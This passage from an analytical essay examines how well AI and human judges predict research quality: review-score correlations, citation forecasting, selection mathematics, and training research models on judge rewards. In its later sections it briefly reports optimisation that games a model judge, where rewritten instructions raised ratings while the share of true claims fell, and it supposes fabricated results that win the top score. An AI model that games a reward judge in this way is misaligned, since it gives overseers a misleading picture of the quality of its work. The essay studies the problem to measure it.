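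Wen and colleagues also checked that the system wasn't relying on superficial features, such as how complicated an idea sounded. They then tested it on unpublished ideas, including some generated by an AI system, and it was 63.6% accurate. This is the more relevant figure for automated research, because published papers rarely describe ideas that failed. If forecasts and results both follow a bell curve, 63.6% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41, which is quite good for a judge that only reads a description.

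Forecasting replications has been harder for machines. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach, which is to train a model on coded features of published studies, such as their statistics, or on the text itself. Youyou and colleagues trained a text model on 388 replicated studies and then used it to score more than 14,000 psychology papers. In *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023) found duplicate papers in that model's training data. Duplicates can make a model look better than it is, because it may be tested on papers it was trained on. They also found that the model's predictions varied with writing style, which an author could change without making the finding any more reliable.

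The newest evidence comes from a public competition that the Center for Open Science ran in 2025 and 2026. Teams estimated the probability that each claim would replicate, and the organisers calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the claim replicated, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
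|---|---|---|---|
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Replication rate, highest-rated fifth of claims | 4 points above the lowest fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate, lowest-rated fifth of claims | – | 33% | 29% |

Forecasts improved greatly after the first round. By then, teams had the first round's outcomes to train on, and the claims in the first two rounds came from SCORE. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, the third round's claims came from a different project, on health behaviour, and the forecasts became less accurate, mainly because high probabilities were too high. With 41 claims, some of this decline could be chance. The published figures are for each team's best model, chosen after the outcomes were known, so they overstate accuracy in all three rounds.

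The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* says that models need to score below 0.20 consistently before automated prediction can help with reviewers' workload. A forecaster who gave every claim either a 72% or a 28% chance of replicating, and whose probabilities were accurate, would score almost exactly 0.20 and be right 72% of the time, which is about as accurate as the human prediction markets.

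## Testing model reviewers against the same outcomes

Developers usually check a model reviewer by comparing its scores with human ones. This is easy because conferences such as ICLR publish their reviews, but it can't show whether the scores predict a paper's later impact. Human scores predict citations only weakly, so a model that copied them perfectly would do no better. Agreement with people, agreement with itself and other models, and accuracy in predicting later outcomes are separate measures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

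### Agreement with human reviewers

Huang and Zhou tried five ways of getting a score from a language model. In direct rating, the model reads one paper and scores it from 1 to 10. Anchor rating adds three similar papers with their human scores. In group rating, the model scores five papers in a single prompt. In the last two methods, the model picks the better of two papers, and scores are calculated from its picks. Elo pairs papers at random, while Swiss uses a tournament that pairs papers with similar records. In the main tests, the model read only the title and abstract, which worked better than a summary of the whole paper.

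On the 232 ICLR papers, direct ratings from GPT-4o-mini had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the average human score. Elo reached 0.41, group rating 0.39, anchor rating 0.37 and Swiss only 0.08. Human scores for those papers were unusually spread out, which inflates the correlation for models and people alike. Across all 11,513 scored submissions, the correlation for direct rating fell to 0.20. A single human reviewer's score had a correlation of 0.445 with the average score from the paper's other reviewers.

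Direct rating was also far too lenient. On the 232 papers, 97% of its scores fell between 6 and 8, and a 6 counts as an acceptance. It gave a 7 to one paper that all three human reviewers had scored 1. Raising the threshold until the model rejected as many papers as people did corrected the leniency, but the decisions were still poor. Human reviewers scored 59.5% of the full pool below 6, so a rule that rejects every paper would match them that often, and no method was more accurate. When Huang and Zhou used ICLR's actual decisions instead, direct rating beat the rule by 0.3 percentage points.

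Accuracy is a harsh test here because it gives credit for rejecting every paper, which is useless to a conference. Cohen's kappa is fairer because it gives no credit for that strategy. Kappa was 0.11 for direct rating with the adjusted threshold and 0.34 for a single human reviewer.

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. The study's other two models, Llama 3.3-70B and gpt-oss-120b, agreed with people even less than it did. All three were much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence of what those models can do.

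Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, found the same weak agreement and leniency in nine open-weight models. No model's scores had a correlation above 0.16 with human scores. When the models read full papers, their average scores ranged from 7.6 to 9.0 out of 10. Reading the full text also made them report more confidence in their scores, including badly wrong ones.

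Newer models do better at separating accepted from rejected papers. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 each review 300 ICLR 2026 papers without web search. The papers were 100 talks ("orals"), 100 posters and 100 rejected papers, matched by topic. All three models rated accepted papers clearly higher than rejected ones, but none rated orals significantly higher than posters. By contrast, the median human rating rose from 4.0 for rejected papers to 5.33 for posters and 6.5 for orals.

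This comparison somewhat favors the human reviewers. Area chairs saw the human ratings when they chose the orals, so those ratings were bound to correlate with the choice. Each paper's human rating was also an average over several reviewers, while each model wrote one review. And in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two committees choosing the top papers from the same pool agreed on only three, so a model may fail to reproduce such a choice without having missed anything about the papers.

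The same problem affects a larger comparison by Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. A text detector had labelled 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. On 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one AI review, the average human score predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.710 for the average AI score. But most of these papers probably had two or three human reviews and only one or two AI reviews, which may explain some of the gap.

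### Agreement among models

A model reviewer can give the same paper different scores on different runs, because its text is generated partly at random. When Huang and Zhou ran direct rating three times on the full pool, the ICC was 0.417, so more than half the variation in a single score was noise from that run. Averaging several runs is an easy way to reduce this noise. On the 232 papers, averaging five runs raised the correlation with human scores from 0.40 to 0.48.

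Errors that recur in every run are harder to remove, and different models seem to share some of them. Baumann and colleagues had AI agents built on GPT and Claude models review 60 ICLR papers. The agents' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The correlation with human scores is a very rough estimate, because with 60 papers its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.4.

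These two numbers determine how much a developer can gain by adding more AI reviewers. Suppose each of k reviewers has a correlation of v with some target and any two of them correlate at c. The correlation between their average and the target is then

V = v√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

As k grows, this approaches v/√c. With v = 0.15 and c = 0.49, one reviewer gives 0.15, an average of three gives 0.18, and adding more reviewers can't raise it above 0.21. If c were 0.1, the limit would be 0.47. A panel of models therefore helps most when its members make different mistakes.

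Baumann and colleagues call the agreement excessive and think it reflects biases that models learn from similar training data. The score correlations alone can't establish that, because the models might agree by detecting something real that human reviewers miss.

The text of the reviews is better evidence. The researchers turned each review into a vector and measured how closely the vectors' directions matched, with 1 meaning identical. Two reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.882 when AI wrote them and 0.811 when people did. The similarity between reviews of different papers is more informative because it can't come from agreement about one paper's merits. It was 0.646 for GPT-5.1, 0.553 for Claude and 0.470 for people. Claude's reviews used the phrase "how does the method handle" for 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in reviews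 of fewer than 1%.

Some of this is only writing style, and the effect was much smaller in real reviews. ICLR reviews labelled as AI-generated had a similarity across papers of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for the rest. People used many different models and prompts to write the AI-labelled reviews and may have edited the results, which probably made them more varied.

### What untrained models predict

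None of this shows whether model scores predict later outcomes. Huang and Zhou tested that on the 126 papers in their citation analysis:

| Source of score | Correlation with citations | Accepted papers only | After controlling for the human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.568 | 0.430 | – |
| Group rating | 0.380 | 0.330 | 0.304 |
| Elo | 0.308 | 0.10 or less | 0.140 |
| Direct rating | 0.238 | 0.10 or less | 0.090 |

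Human scores predicted citations better than any model method. Among accepted papers, direct rating and Elo scores barely correlated with citations. Most of their overall correlation came from separating likely acceptances from likely rejections, so they would be useful for filtering papers but not for picking the best one.

Group rating was the exception. Its scores correlated with human scores at only 0.242 on these papers, but they predicted citations moderately well even among papers that people rated equally. Combining group ratings with human scores should raise the correlation with citations from 0.568 to about 0.62, a small gain that requires putting five papers' abstracts in one prompt. Rating several papers together may lead the model to use more of the scale.

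There are reasons for caution, though. Group rating's figures are averages over three runs, while the other methods' figures come from a single run. Papers listed earlier in the prompt got higher scores regardless of content. With 126 papers, the difference between 0.380 and 0.308 could easily be due to chance. Huang and Zhou present the result as something to test further.

Akella and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b predicted citations slightly better than human reviewers did. On papers with long-term citation data, its scores correlated with five-year citations at 0.21, compared with 0.14 for human scores. It was also slightly better at identifying papers in the most cited 1% of their field, with an AUC of 0.600 against 0.573. A model can therefore predict citations about as well as reviewers do, even when its scores almost completely disagree with theirs.

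The model's lead over people is less certain. A follow-up test used 976 papers from the same set, and if the main comparison used a similar number, the gap between 0.21 and 0.14 is under two standard errors. gpt-oss-120b was also the best of nine models, so its high score is partly luck. It may also have benefited from memory, since papers with five years of citations came out well before the model did, and its training data could have included discussion of the famous ones.

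The model also gave lower scores to disruptive papers, which later authors tend to cite without also citing the earlier work those papers built on. The correlation between scores and disruption was −0.21 for gpt-oss-120b and −0.09 for people. A developer who chose the model for its citation forecasts would also get a reviewer that favors work extending existing lines of research more than people do.

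A test in finance carries less risk of memorisation. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o review 276 papers from finance conferences held in 2024, after its training data ended. They checked which papers appeared in one of the three leading finance journals within two years. Papers that scored one standard deviation higher were 2.9 percentage points more likely to be published there, on a base rate of 6.5%. They also asked GPT-4o whether each paper had been published, and it could not answer for 90% of them, even when given the authors' names.

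GPT-4o also gave separate scores for correctness, clarity, originality and significance. Only the first two predicted publication. GPT-5's correctness score also predicted publication, while its originality and significance scores did not. Lu and colleagues conclude that models can check whether research is correct but not whether it matters.

Models would be less useful for choosing research ideas if they judged significance less well than correctness, but the evidence that they do is thin. Only 18 of the 276 papers reached a top journal. For GPT-5, the coefficient was 0.68 for correctness and 0.39 for significance, each with a standard error of about 0.29. The difference is smaller than its own standard error, so the data don't show that GPT-5 judges correctness better than significance. For GPT-4o, the gap was wider, at 0.69 against −0.14, or roughly two standard errors. The outcome is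 also an editor's decision, which is weak evidence of how much the work will matter later.

### Training a judge on citations

A developer can train a model on outcomes instead of asking a general model to judge papers. Tong and colleagues trained Scientific Judge this way on 720,341 pairs of arXiv papers. The papers in each pair came from the same subfield and had similar dates, but one had clearly more citations. The model reads both titles, abstracts and dates, writes out its reasoning, and predicts which paper has more citations. It makes eight attempts at each pair, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The training algorithm then makes the reasoning behind the correct attempts more likely.

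The most accurate version, built on the fairly small open model Qwen3-30B, was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a much stronger general model, scored 81.6% without this training. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the two models are effectively tied overall. In computer science, GPT-5.4 was ahead by 87.5% to 83.5%.

A pick counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders, A before B and B before A. This guards against a bias toward whichever paper comes first, but it also means random guessing scores 25% rather than 50%. One very small model's score rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, and much of that gain must have come from learning to answer consistently.

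Several checks suggest that the trained judge learned something general. It scored 83.1% on pairs of papers from 2025, after its training period. Tong and colleagues used citation counts from July 2026 for those papers, so the judge was predicting at most 19 months of citations. The gains persisted when both papers were by the same computer scientist or on closely related topics, so famous names and popular subjects can't fully explain them. But on biology preprints, accuracy rose only from 65.0% to 70.6%.

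An accuracy of 82.7% looks far better than anything human reviewers have managed, but it isn't comparable with the correlations in earlier sections. If scores and outcomes both follow a bell curve, a judge with correlation r picks the better of two random papers with probability

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A correlation of 0.4 gives 63%. To reach 82.7% on random pairs, a judge would need a correlation of 0.86.

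The test pairs weren't random, however. The more cited paper had to lead by at least 32 citations and have at least twice as many as the other. To see how much this helps, put scores and outcomes on scales with a standard deviation of 1. If two papers' outcomes differ by g, their scores differ by rg on average, and the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r²)). The judge is right whenever the noise doesn't reverse the order, so

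accuracy = Φ(rg / √(2(1 − r²)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x.

| Judge's correlation with the outcome | Random pairs | Outcomes 1 standard deviation apart | 2 apart | 3 apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 56% | 61% | 67% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 62% | 73% | 82% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 70% | 86% | 94% |

A judge with a correlation of 0.4 can score 62% or 82%, depending on how far apart the papers are in citations. Scientific Judge's 82.7% would imply a correlation of about 0.80 if the typical gap were one standard deviation, 0.55 if it were two and 0.41 if it were three. The gap in standard deviations depends on how widely citations vary in each field. If the logarithm (base 10) of citations has a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, papers with 64 and 5 citations are about two standard deviations apart.

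Human reviewers would also be much more accurate on such pairs. The adjusted correlation of 0.35 between ICLR review scores and citations implies that reviewers would pick the more-cited paper in 61% of random pairs, but in 79% of pairs whose citations are three standard deviations apart. Nobody has tested human reviewers and Scientific Judge on the same pairs, so Scientific Judge's accuracy doesn't show that it beats peer review.

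Accuracy also rises with the score gap in real data. GPT-4o-mini's Elo ratings put 64.5% of Huang and Zhou's pairs in the same order as human scores, and more than 75% of the pairs at least four points apart. The version of Scientific Judge that scored 82.7% on citations scored 88.5% at predicting which of two ICLR papers had better reviews. But Tong and colleagues drew those pairs from the top and bottom tenths of each year's papers, and the typical gap was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. An AI research system choosing between its own best ideas will have to compare ideas that are much closer in quality.

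### Checking ReviewGuard's headline result

*ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among papers that conferences rejected and other venues later published, a model reviewer's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, compared with 0.492 for human reviewers.

They built ReviewGuard in two stages from a small open model, Qwen2-7B. First they trained it to imitate human reviews. Then they used reinforcement learning to bring its ratings closer to citations. A paper with c citations gets a target of c/5, up to a maximum of 10, and a rating r earns

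reward = 10 − 1.8 × |r − target| + bonus

The bonus is 4 points if the paper has more than 150 citations and the rating is at least 7. For a paper with 25 citations, the target is 5, so a rating of 5 scores 10 points and a rating of 7 scores 6.4. For a paper with 200 citations, the target is 10, and a rating of 7 scores 8.6, including the bonus.

The headline figure covers only the 1,000 most cited of 2,365 papers, which nobody could have identified at the time of review. On all 2,365, ReviewGuard's correlation was 0.612. Leaving out the less cited papers narrows the range of citation counts, which should lower the correlation to about 0.40 under the usual bell-curve assumptions, but it rose. Rasool and colleagues attribute the rise to noise among rarely cited papers. That might explain part of it, since the order of papers with one or two citations is close to random, but the rise is large.

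The human correlation of 0.492 is even harder to accept. Rasool and colleagues divided the 1,000 papers into ten groups by citations. Human ratings averaged 5.32 in the most cited group, which averaged 214 citations per paper, and 5.06 in the least cited, which averaged 5.8, with no steady trend in between. If human ratings varied by about one point from paper to paper, roughly as average ICLR scores do, the correlation would be about 0.05. For it to be 0.492, the ratings would have to vary by only about a tenth of a point. Either the reported correlation or the group averages must be wrong. ReviewGuard's average ratings fall fairly steadily, from 6.48 in the most cited group to 5.37 in the least cited, so the model may still be better than the reviewers at ordering these papers.

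It is also unclear whether the model had already seen the test papers. Rasool and colleagues state that they tested only on submissions from 2024 and 2025 and that none of the 1,000 papers were in the first stage's training data. But they also describe all 2,365 papers as the test set, and they drew those from rejected submissions across the whole dataset, which starts in 2018. They report 20,861 reviews for the first stage of training, exactly the number of papers in the whole dataset. They also describe the citation counts as covering two years after publication, but they collected the counts in December 2025, so papers rejected that year could not have two years of citations.

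ReviewGuard also rated 10.2% of the highly cited rejected papers at least 7, while human reviewers rated 1.8% that high. This comparison favours the model. Conferences had rejected these papers largely because of low human ratings, so few could have had human ratings that high. ReviewGuard's ratings were also 0.97 points higher on average, so more papers of every kind would pass a fixed threshold. A fairer test would have the model and the reviewers each pick the same number of papers, then count how many became highly cited.

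On the 1,000 most cited accepted papers, ReviewGuard's correlation was 0.427, against 0.289 for the first-stage model and 0.18 for human reviewers. The human figure is close to what other studies have found for accepted papers. But Rasool and colleagues used all 5,567 accepted papers, including these 1,000, in the second stage of training, with their citation counts as the reward. The 0.427 therefore partly measures how well ReviewGuard fits papers it was trained on, and it can't count as a forecast. It also makes the headline result harder to believe, because the model supposedly did far better on rejected papers it had never seen than on accepted papers from its own training data.

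## Calculating what selection by a weak judge gains

The correlations between scores and outcomes in the last four sections mostly range from about 0.05 to 0.6. A developer needs to know how much better the research will be if a judge with a correlation in that range picks it.

### Picking the top-scored candidate

Put the score S and the true value V on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Assume they are jointly normal, so that both follow a bell curve and the relation between them is a straight line with equal scatter everywhere. If their correlation is r, then

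V = rS + √(1 − r²) × E

where E is the part of a candidate's value that the score misses. E averages zero and is unrelated to S, so picking the top-scored of n candidates leaves it at zero on average. Only the first term contributes:

expected gain = r × m(n)

Here m(n) is the average value of the largest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. The gain is how much better the selected candidate is, on average, than one picked at random. *What is the value of experimentation & measurement?* (2019) derives the expected true value at every rank, not just the top one.

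m(n) has no exact formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares ways to compute it and gives 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100. For 1,000 draws, it is 3.24.

| Judge's correlation with true value | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 0.57 | 0.88 | 1.43 | 1.85 |
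| 1 (perfect) | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

A correlation of 0.2 is at the top of the usual range for review scores and citations among accepted papers. When a judge with that correlation picks its highest-scored candidate out of 100, the pick is on average 0.50 standard deviations above the mean, slightly less than a perfect judge gains by choosing between two. About 30% of the time, the pick is worse than the average candidate.

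Producing more candidates is an expensive way to make up for a weak judge. At r = 0.2, going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds only 0.15 standard deviations. If each candidate were a finished paper at FARS's cost of about $1,120, the extra 900 would cost about $1 million. Raising r from 0.2 to 0.3 with the original 100 candidates adds 0.25 standard deviations. A judge at r = 0.2 would need about 7,000 candidates to match that.

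In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) found the same pattern in a model of drug discovery. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation between a screening test and the clinical result by 0.1 helped more than screening ten times as many drugs. When the correlation was very low, screening more drugs barely helped.

The gain also depends on how varied the candidates are. If a score is the true value plus independent noise, then, as *Ordinal Optimisation and the Offline Multiple Noisy Secretary Problem* (2021) sets out, the correlation is

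r = 1 / √(1 + noise variance / value variance)

At r = 0.4, the noise has 5.25 times the variance of the true values. If a developer uses the same judge on candidates whose true values have half the standard deviation, that ratio rises to 21 and r falls to 0.21. The gain from picking the best of 100 then falls from 1.00 to 0.27 on the original scale, because both r and the standard deviation are smaller. A system that writes 100 variations on one idea therefore gains much less from selection than the gains listed in the table.

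### What more judges add

A panel can have a higher correlation with true value than any of its members. For k judges who correlate with one another at c, the formula used earlier for panels of model reviewers gives

panel validity = r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

This is r divided by the standard deviation of the judges' average score, and its limit is r/√c. According to Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Hogarth published the formula in 1978 for panels of human experts. For judges with r = 0.2:

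| Judges | Validity if c = 0.33 | Gain, best of 100 | Validity if c = 0.8 | Gain, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| No limit | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

The scores of two ICLR reviewers correlate at about 0.33. With judges like that, a developer who has 1,000 reviews to allocate gains more from ten reviews of each of 100 candidates (0.80) than from one review of each of 1,000 candidates (0.65). If the judges' scores correlate at 0.8, ten reviews per candidate gain only 0.55, so reviewing more candidates is better, provided they are easy to produce.

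Copies of one model tend to be like the judges that agree at 0.8, or to agree even more, because they have the same training and repeat the same mistakes. Once a few runs have averaged out the randomness, further copies add nothing, and ten copies set to answer without any randomness give the same answer as one.

Using different models helps more, though less than their number suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared the answers of nine models from seven families with the majority answer of 100 people on whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

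Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)c), where k is the number of models and c is the correlation between their errors. The nine models amount to 2.2 effective votes. A panel's validity is a single judge's validity, r, multiplied by the square root of the effective votes, so a panel like this would raise a validity of 0.2 to about 0.30. This calculation strictly requires the correlation between scores, but at r = 0.2 about 96% of a score's variance is error, so the two correlations are almost the same.

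Other panels give similar numbers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shopping. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so the 21 votes were worth about 2.6 independent ones. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the scores of 13 models correlated at 0.49 to 0.71 depending on the dataset, so even an unlimited panel of such models would be worth only 1.4 to 2.0 independent judges. None of these tasks involved judging research, where the correlations could be higher or lower.

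Some of these panels didn't clearly beat their best member. Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no clear gain from taking the median of several judges on any of seven datasets. Comparing a panel with its best member is harsh for research judges, because a developer can't know which judge is best until outcomes arrive. Until then, a panel at least protects against choosing a bad one.

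A weaker judge can be the better addition if it makes different mistakes. Pairing two judges that each have a validity of r = 0.2 gives a combined validity of 0.21 if their scores correlate at 0.8. Replacing the second judge with one whose validity is only 0.15 raises the combined validity to 0.24 if its scores correlate at 0.1 with the first judge's.

Human experts can be redundant too. Broomell and Budescu describe a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages from the same five facts. Their forecasts correlated at 0.60, so the thirteen were equivalent to about 1.6 independent forecasters.

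### What a filter removes

Suppose a system has 1,000 proposals, of which the 100 most valuable are good enough to be worth running. A judge with r = 0.2 scores them all, and the system discards those with the lowest scores. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, the counts are:

| Proposals discarded | Good ones lost | Others removed | Good share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
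| 100 | 5 | 95 | 10.6% |
| 500 | 36 | 464 | 12.8% |
| 900 | 83 | 817 | 17% |

Discarding half the proposals at random would lose 50 good ones, 14 more than the judge loses. With the judge, the system runs about 7.8 proposals for each good one it finds, down from 10. A judge with r = 0.4 would lose 23 good proposals instead of 36.

Whether the filter is worthwhile depends on what is scarce. If proposals are easy to generate and experiments take a lot of resources, losing 36 good proposals hardly matters, because the system can generate more. A funder choosing among a field's best ideas can't replace the ones it turns down, so it should filter more lightly.

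Scannell and Bosley found that adding a second test can make selection worse when it agrees closely with the first but has little relation to the outcome. A candidate that passes both such tests has probably benefited from an error they share.

A weak judge is more useful when the final choice is based on real results. If a judge with r = 0.2 scores 100 candidates, running the ten with the highest scores and choosing the best result gains about 1.86 standard deviations on average, assuming that running a candidate reveals its true value. Choosing the judge's top candidate without running any gains 0.50. Running ten candidates chosen at random gains 1.54, so most of the benefit comes from the experiments and about 0.3 from the judge.

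### When the assumptions fail

A few papers matter far more than the rest, so scientific value doesn't follow a bell curve. Suppose instead that the base-10 logarithm of value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that a candidate one standard deviation above the median is worth about three times the median candidate. If a judge's scores correlate at 0.2 with that logarithm, the candidate it scores highest out of 100 is worth, on average, about 1.7 times the average candidate.

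When value is this unequal, the absolute gain from a weak judge is larger and may be well worth having, but the judge's mistakes also lose more. A perfect judge's pick would be worth more than ten times the average, so the weak judge captures about 8% of the possible gain, down from 20% when value follows a bell curve. The average value of the weak judge's picks also depends on rare successes, and slightly more than half of those picks would be worth less than the average candidate.

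These gains assume that the judge's scores remain informative among the best candidates. Suppose expected value rises by 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation of score up to the 90th percentile, then stops rising. Choosing the top-scored of 100 candidates then gains 0.26 standard deviations instead of 0.50. Choosing from a million gains no more than that, which is about the gain from choosing among six if scores were informative across the whole range. This plateau reduces the gain from best-of-n selection but barely affects a filter that removes the worst tenth.

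The evidence is mixed on whether real review scores stop being informative near the top. NeurIPS committees barely agreed on their top papers, but the relation between NIH scores and citations was steepest among the best-scored grants. If the relation gets steeper near the top, the table understates the gain.

Heavy-tailed errors can do more damage because they can make stronger selection worse than weaker selection. An error is heavy-tailed if very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a score as true value plus an independent error. It proves that if the error's tail is heavy enough compared with the tail of true value, the average value of candidates scoring above a threshold approaches the average for all candidates as the threshold rises, so very strong selection gains almost nothing.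 If extreme errors are as rare as under a bell curve and value has no upper limit, the average value keeps rising.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains the difference by how a candidate gets an extreme score. If value and error both follow bell curves, an extreme score most likely combines a fairly high value with a fairly large error, because an extreme amount of either is so rare. If error has a heavy tail, one enormous error is more likely than a moderate amount of both. If true value has the heavier tail, extreme scores mostly come from extremely good candidates.

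Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n selection with up to 65,536 candidates. They set the standard deviation of the error to half that of true value, which implies a correlation of 0.89 between score and true value, far higher than any research judge achieves. The true value of the pick kept rising with more candidates when the errors followed a bell curve, but when they were moderately heavy-tailed, it peaked at around 100 to 1,000 candidates in five of six cases and then declined. A high correlation therefore doesn't guarantee that strong selection is safe, and with a weaker judge whose errors have the same shape, the peak should come at fewer candidates.

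It isn't clear how often real judges make such errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the models' scores looked close to a bell curve on most of the text they tried. A reviewer who scores from 1 to 10 can't make an unlimited error, but also can't express how much better an extraordinary paper is.

A capped score can still fail in much the same way. Suppose a judge has r = 0.4, but 1% of candidates contain something that gets them the top score regardless of their value, such as a fabricated result that the judge fails to notice. Whenever one of these is present, it wins, and the expected gain is zero. The chance that none is present is 0.99ⁿ, so

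expected gain = 0.99ⁿ × 0.4 × m(n)

For 10 candidates this is 0.56. It peaks at about 0.61 with 22 or 23 candidates, then falls to 0.37 for 100 and almost zero for 1,000. A validation study of 100 papers would include only about one such case, so its correlation might look normal.

The theorems also assume that errors are unrelated to value, and Kwa and colleagues give an example where they are related. A judge scores very good and very bad candidates exactly right, but makes bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 2 on everything within one standard deviation of average. These errors are unbiased and have light tails, yet a score above 5 is thousands of times more likely to come from an ordinary candidate with a lucky error than from an exceptional one, so strong selection again gains nothing.

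Selection by a model can still work in practice. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) had Claude Sonnet make claims about how changes to a neural network affect its accuracy, and checked each claim against a complete table of results. In one arrangement, the model drafted 30 claims and chose 10. About 83% of the chosen claims were true, compared with 79% when it wrote only ten. The chosen claims also scored higher than random picks from the same drafts on a measure that gives more credit for true claims that other models doubted, but much of that gain came from about ten recurring claims.

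Yang and Shi also let an optimiser rewrite the instructions for generating claims to raise a model judge's ratings. The ratings went up, and the share of true claims fell by 46–68%. They tested only one set of optimised instructions, but the share fell for all three models that used it. The best-of-n formula can't predict this drop, because it assumes the candidates stay the same while the judge chooses among them.

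## Training a research model on a judge's scores

When a developer trains a model on a judge's scores, the candidates change too, and the judge's mistakes shape everything the model writes afterwards. Many systems use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with those of the model's other answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

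If four ideas get rewards of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the average is 0.6. The last idea is 0.3 above the average, and dividing that by the standard deviation of about 0.19 gives it an advantage of 1.6. Training makes ideas with positive advantages more likely and ideas with negative advantages less likely.

A judge that scores every idea too high by the same amount doesn't harm training, because subtracting the average score removes the excess. But the judge has to rank several ideas that one model wrote for the same prompt, and these are usually much closer in quality than the papers developers use to validate a judge.

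### Four kinds of reward

The simplest reward is a predicted review score. In *AlphaResearch*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 24,445 ICLR submissions to predict a paper's average rating from its abstract. On 100 submissions to ICLR 2025, it correctly predicted whether the rating was above 5.5 72% of the time. Three researchers were right 65% of the time, GPT-5 53%, and the same model before this training 37%.

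With 100 papers, the 95% confidence interval around 72% is about 62% to 80%, so the reward model may be no more accurate than people. It also may not be much more accurate than a rule that rejects every paper. Untrained models tend to rate almost every paper highly. If the untrained model did so here, only about 37% of the papers were above 5.5, and rejecting all of them would have been right about 63% of the time.

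AlphaResearch uses the reward model to filter ideas and doesn't retrain the model that proposes them. OpenAI's o4-mini proposes a way to improve an algorithm, and the reward model predicts a rating for it. The system discards the idea if the rating is too low, and otherwise writes and runs the code. On a problem about packing circles into a square, the filter rejected 151 ideas, of which 108 failed when run and 43 worked. Yu and colleagues count the 108 failures as correct rejections, for an accuracy of 71.5%. But they also report that 28.9% of executed ideas on this problem succeeded, almost the same as the 28.5% of rejected ideas. Unless those figures come from very different stages of the search, the filter didn't predict whether an idea would work.

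The system still beat the best human results on two of eight problems, because it chose which ideas to keep by running the code. A developer could use the same predicted rating as the reward in GRPO, but then nothing would catch the reward model's errors.

Tong and colleagues did train a model on a judge's preferences. Their Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes several follow-up ideas. Scientific Judge, the reward model they had trained on citations, compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is its win rate:

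reward = wins / (number of ideas − 1)

With four ideas there are six comparisons, and an idea that beats two of the other three gets a reward of 0.67. Comparing two ideas is easier than scoring one alone. But the average reward in a group is always one half, however good the ideas are, so it can't be used to tell whether they are improving.

Tong and colleagues had three other language models vote on which of two ideas had more potential impact. The larger version of Scientific Thinker beat its starting model on 81.5% of 200 papers, and on 83.0% of 200 papers published after the training period. The same training with a reward model not trained on citations gave win rates of 73.0% and 70.5%, so roughly three-quarters of the improvement over 50% on the first set, and three-fifths on the second, did not require citation data. Training on citations still seems to help, since the gap between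 the two win rates on the later papers is about three standard errors.

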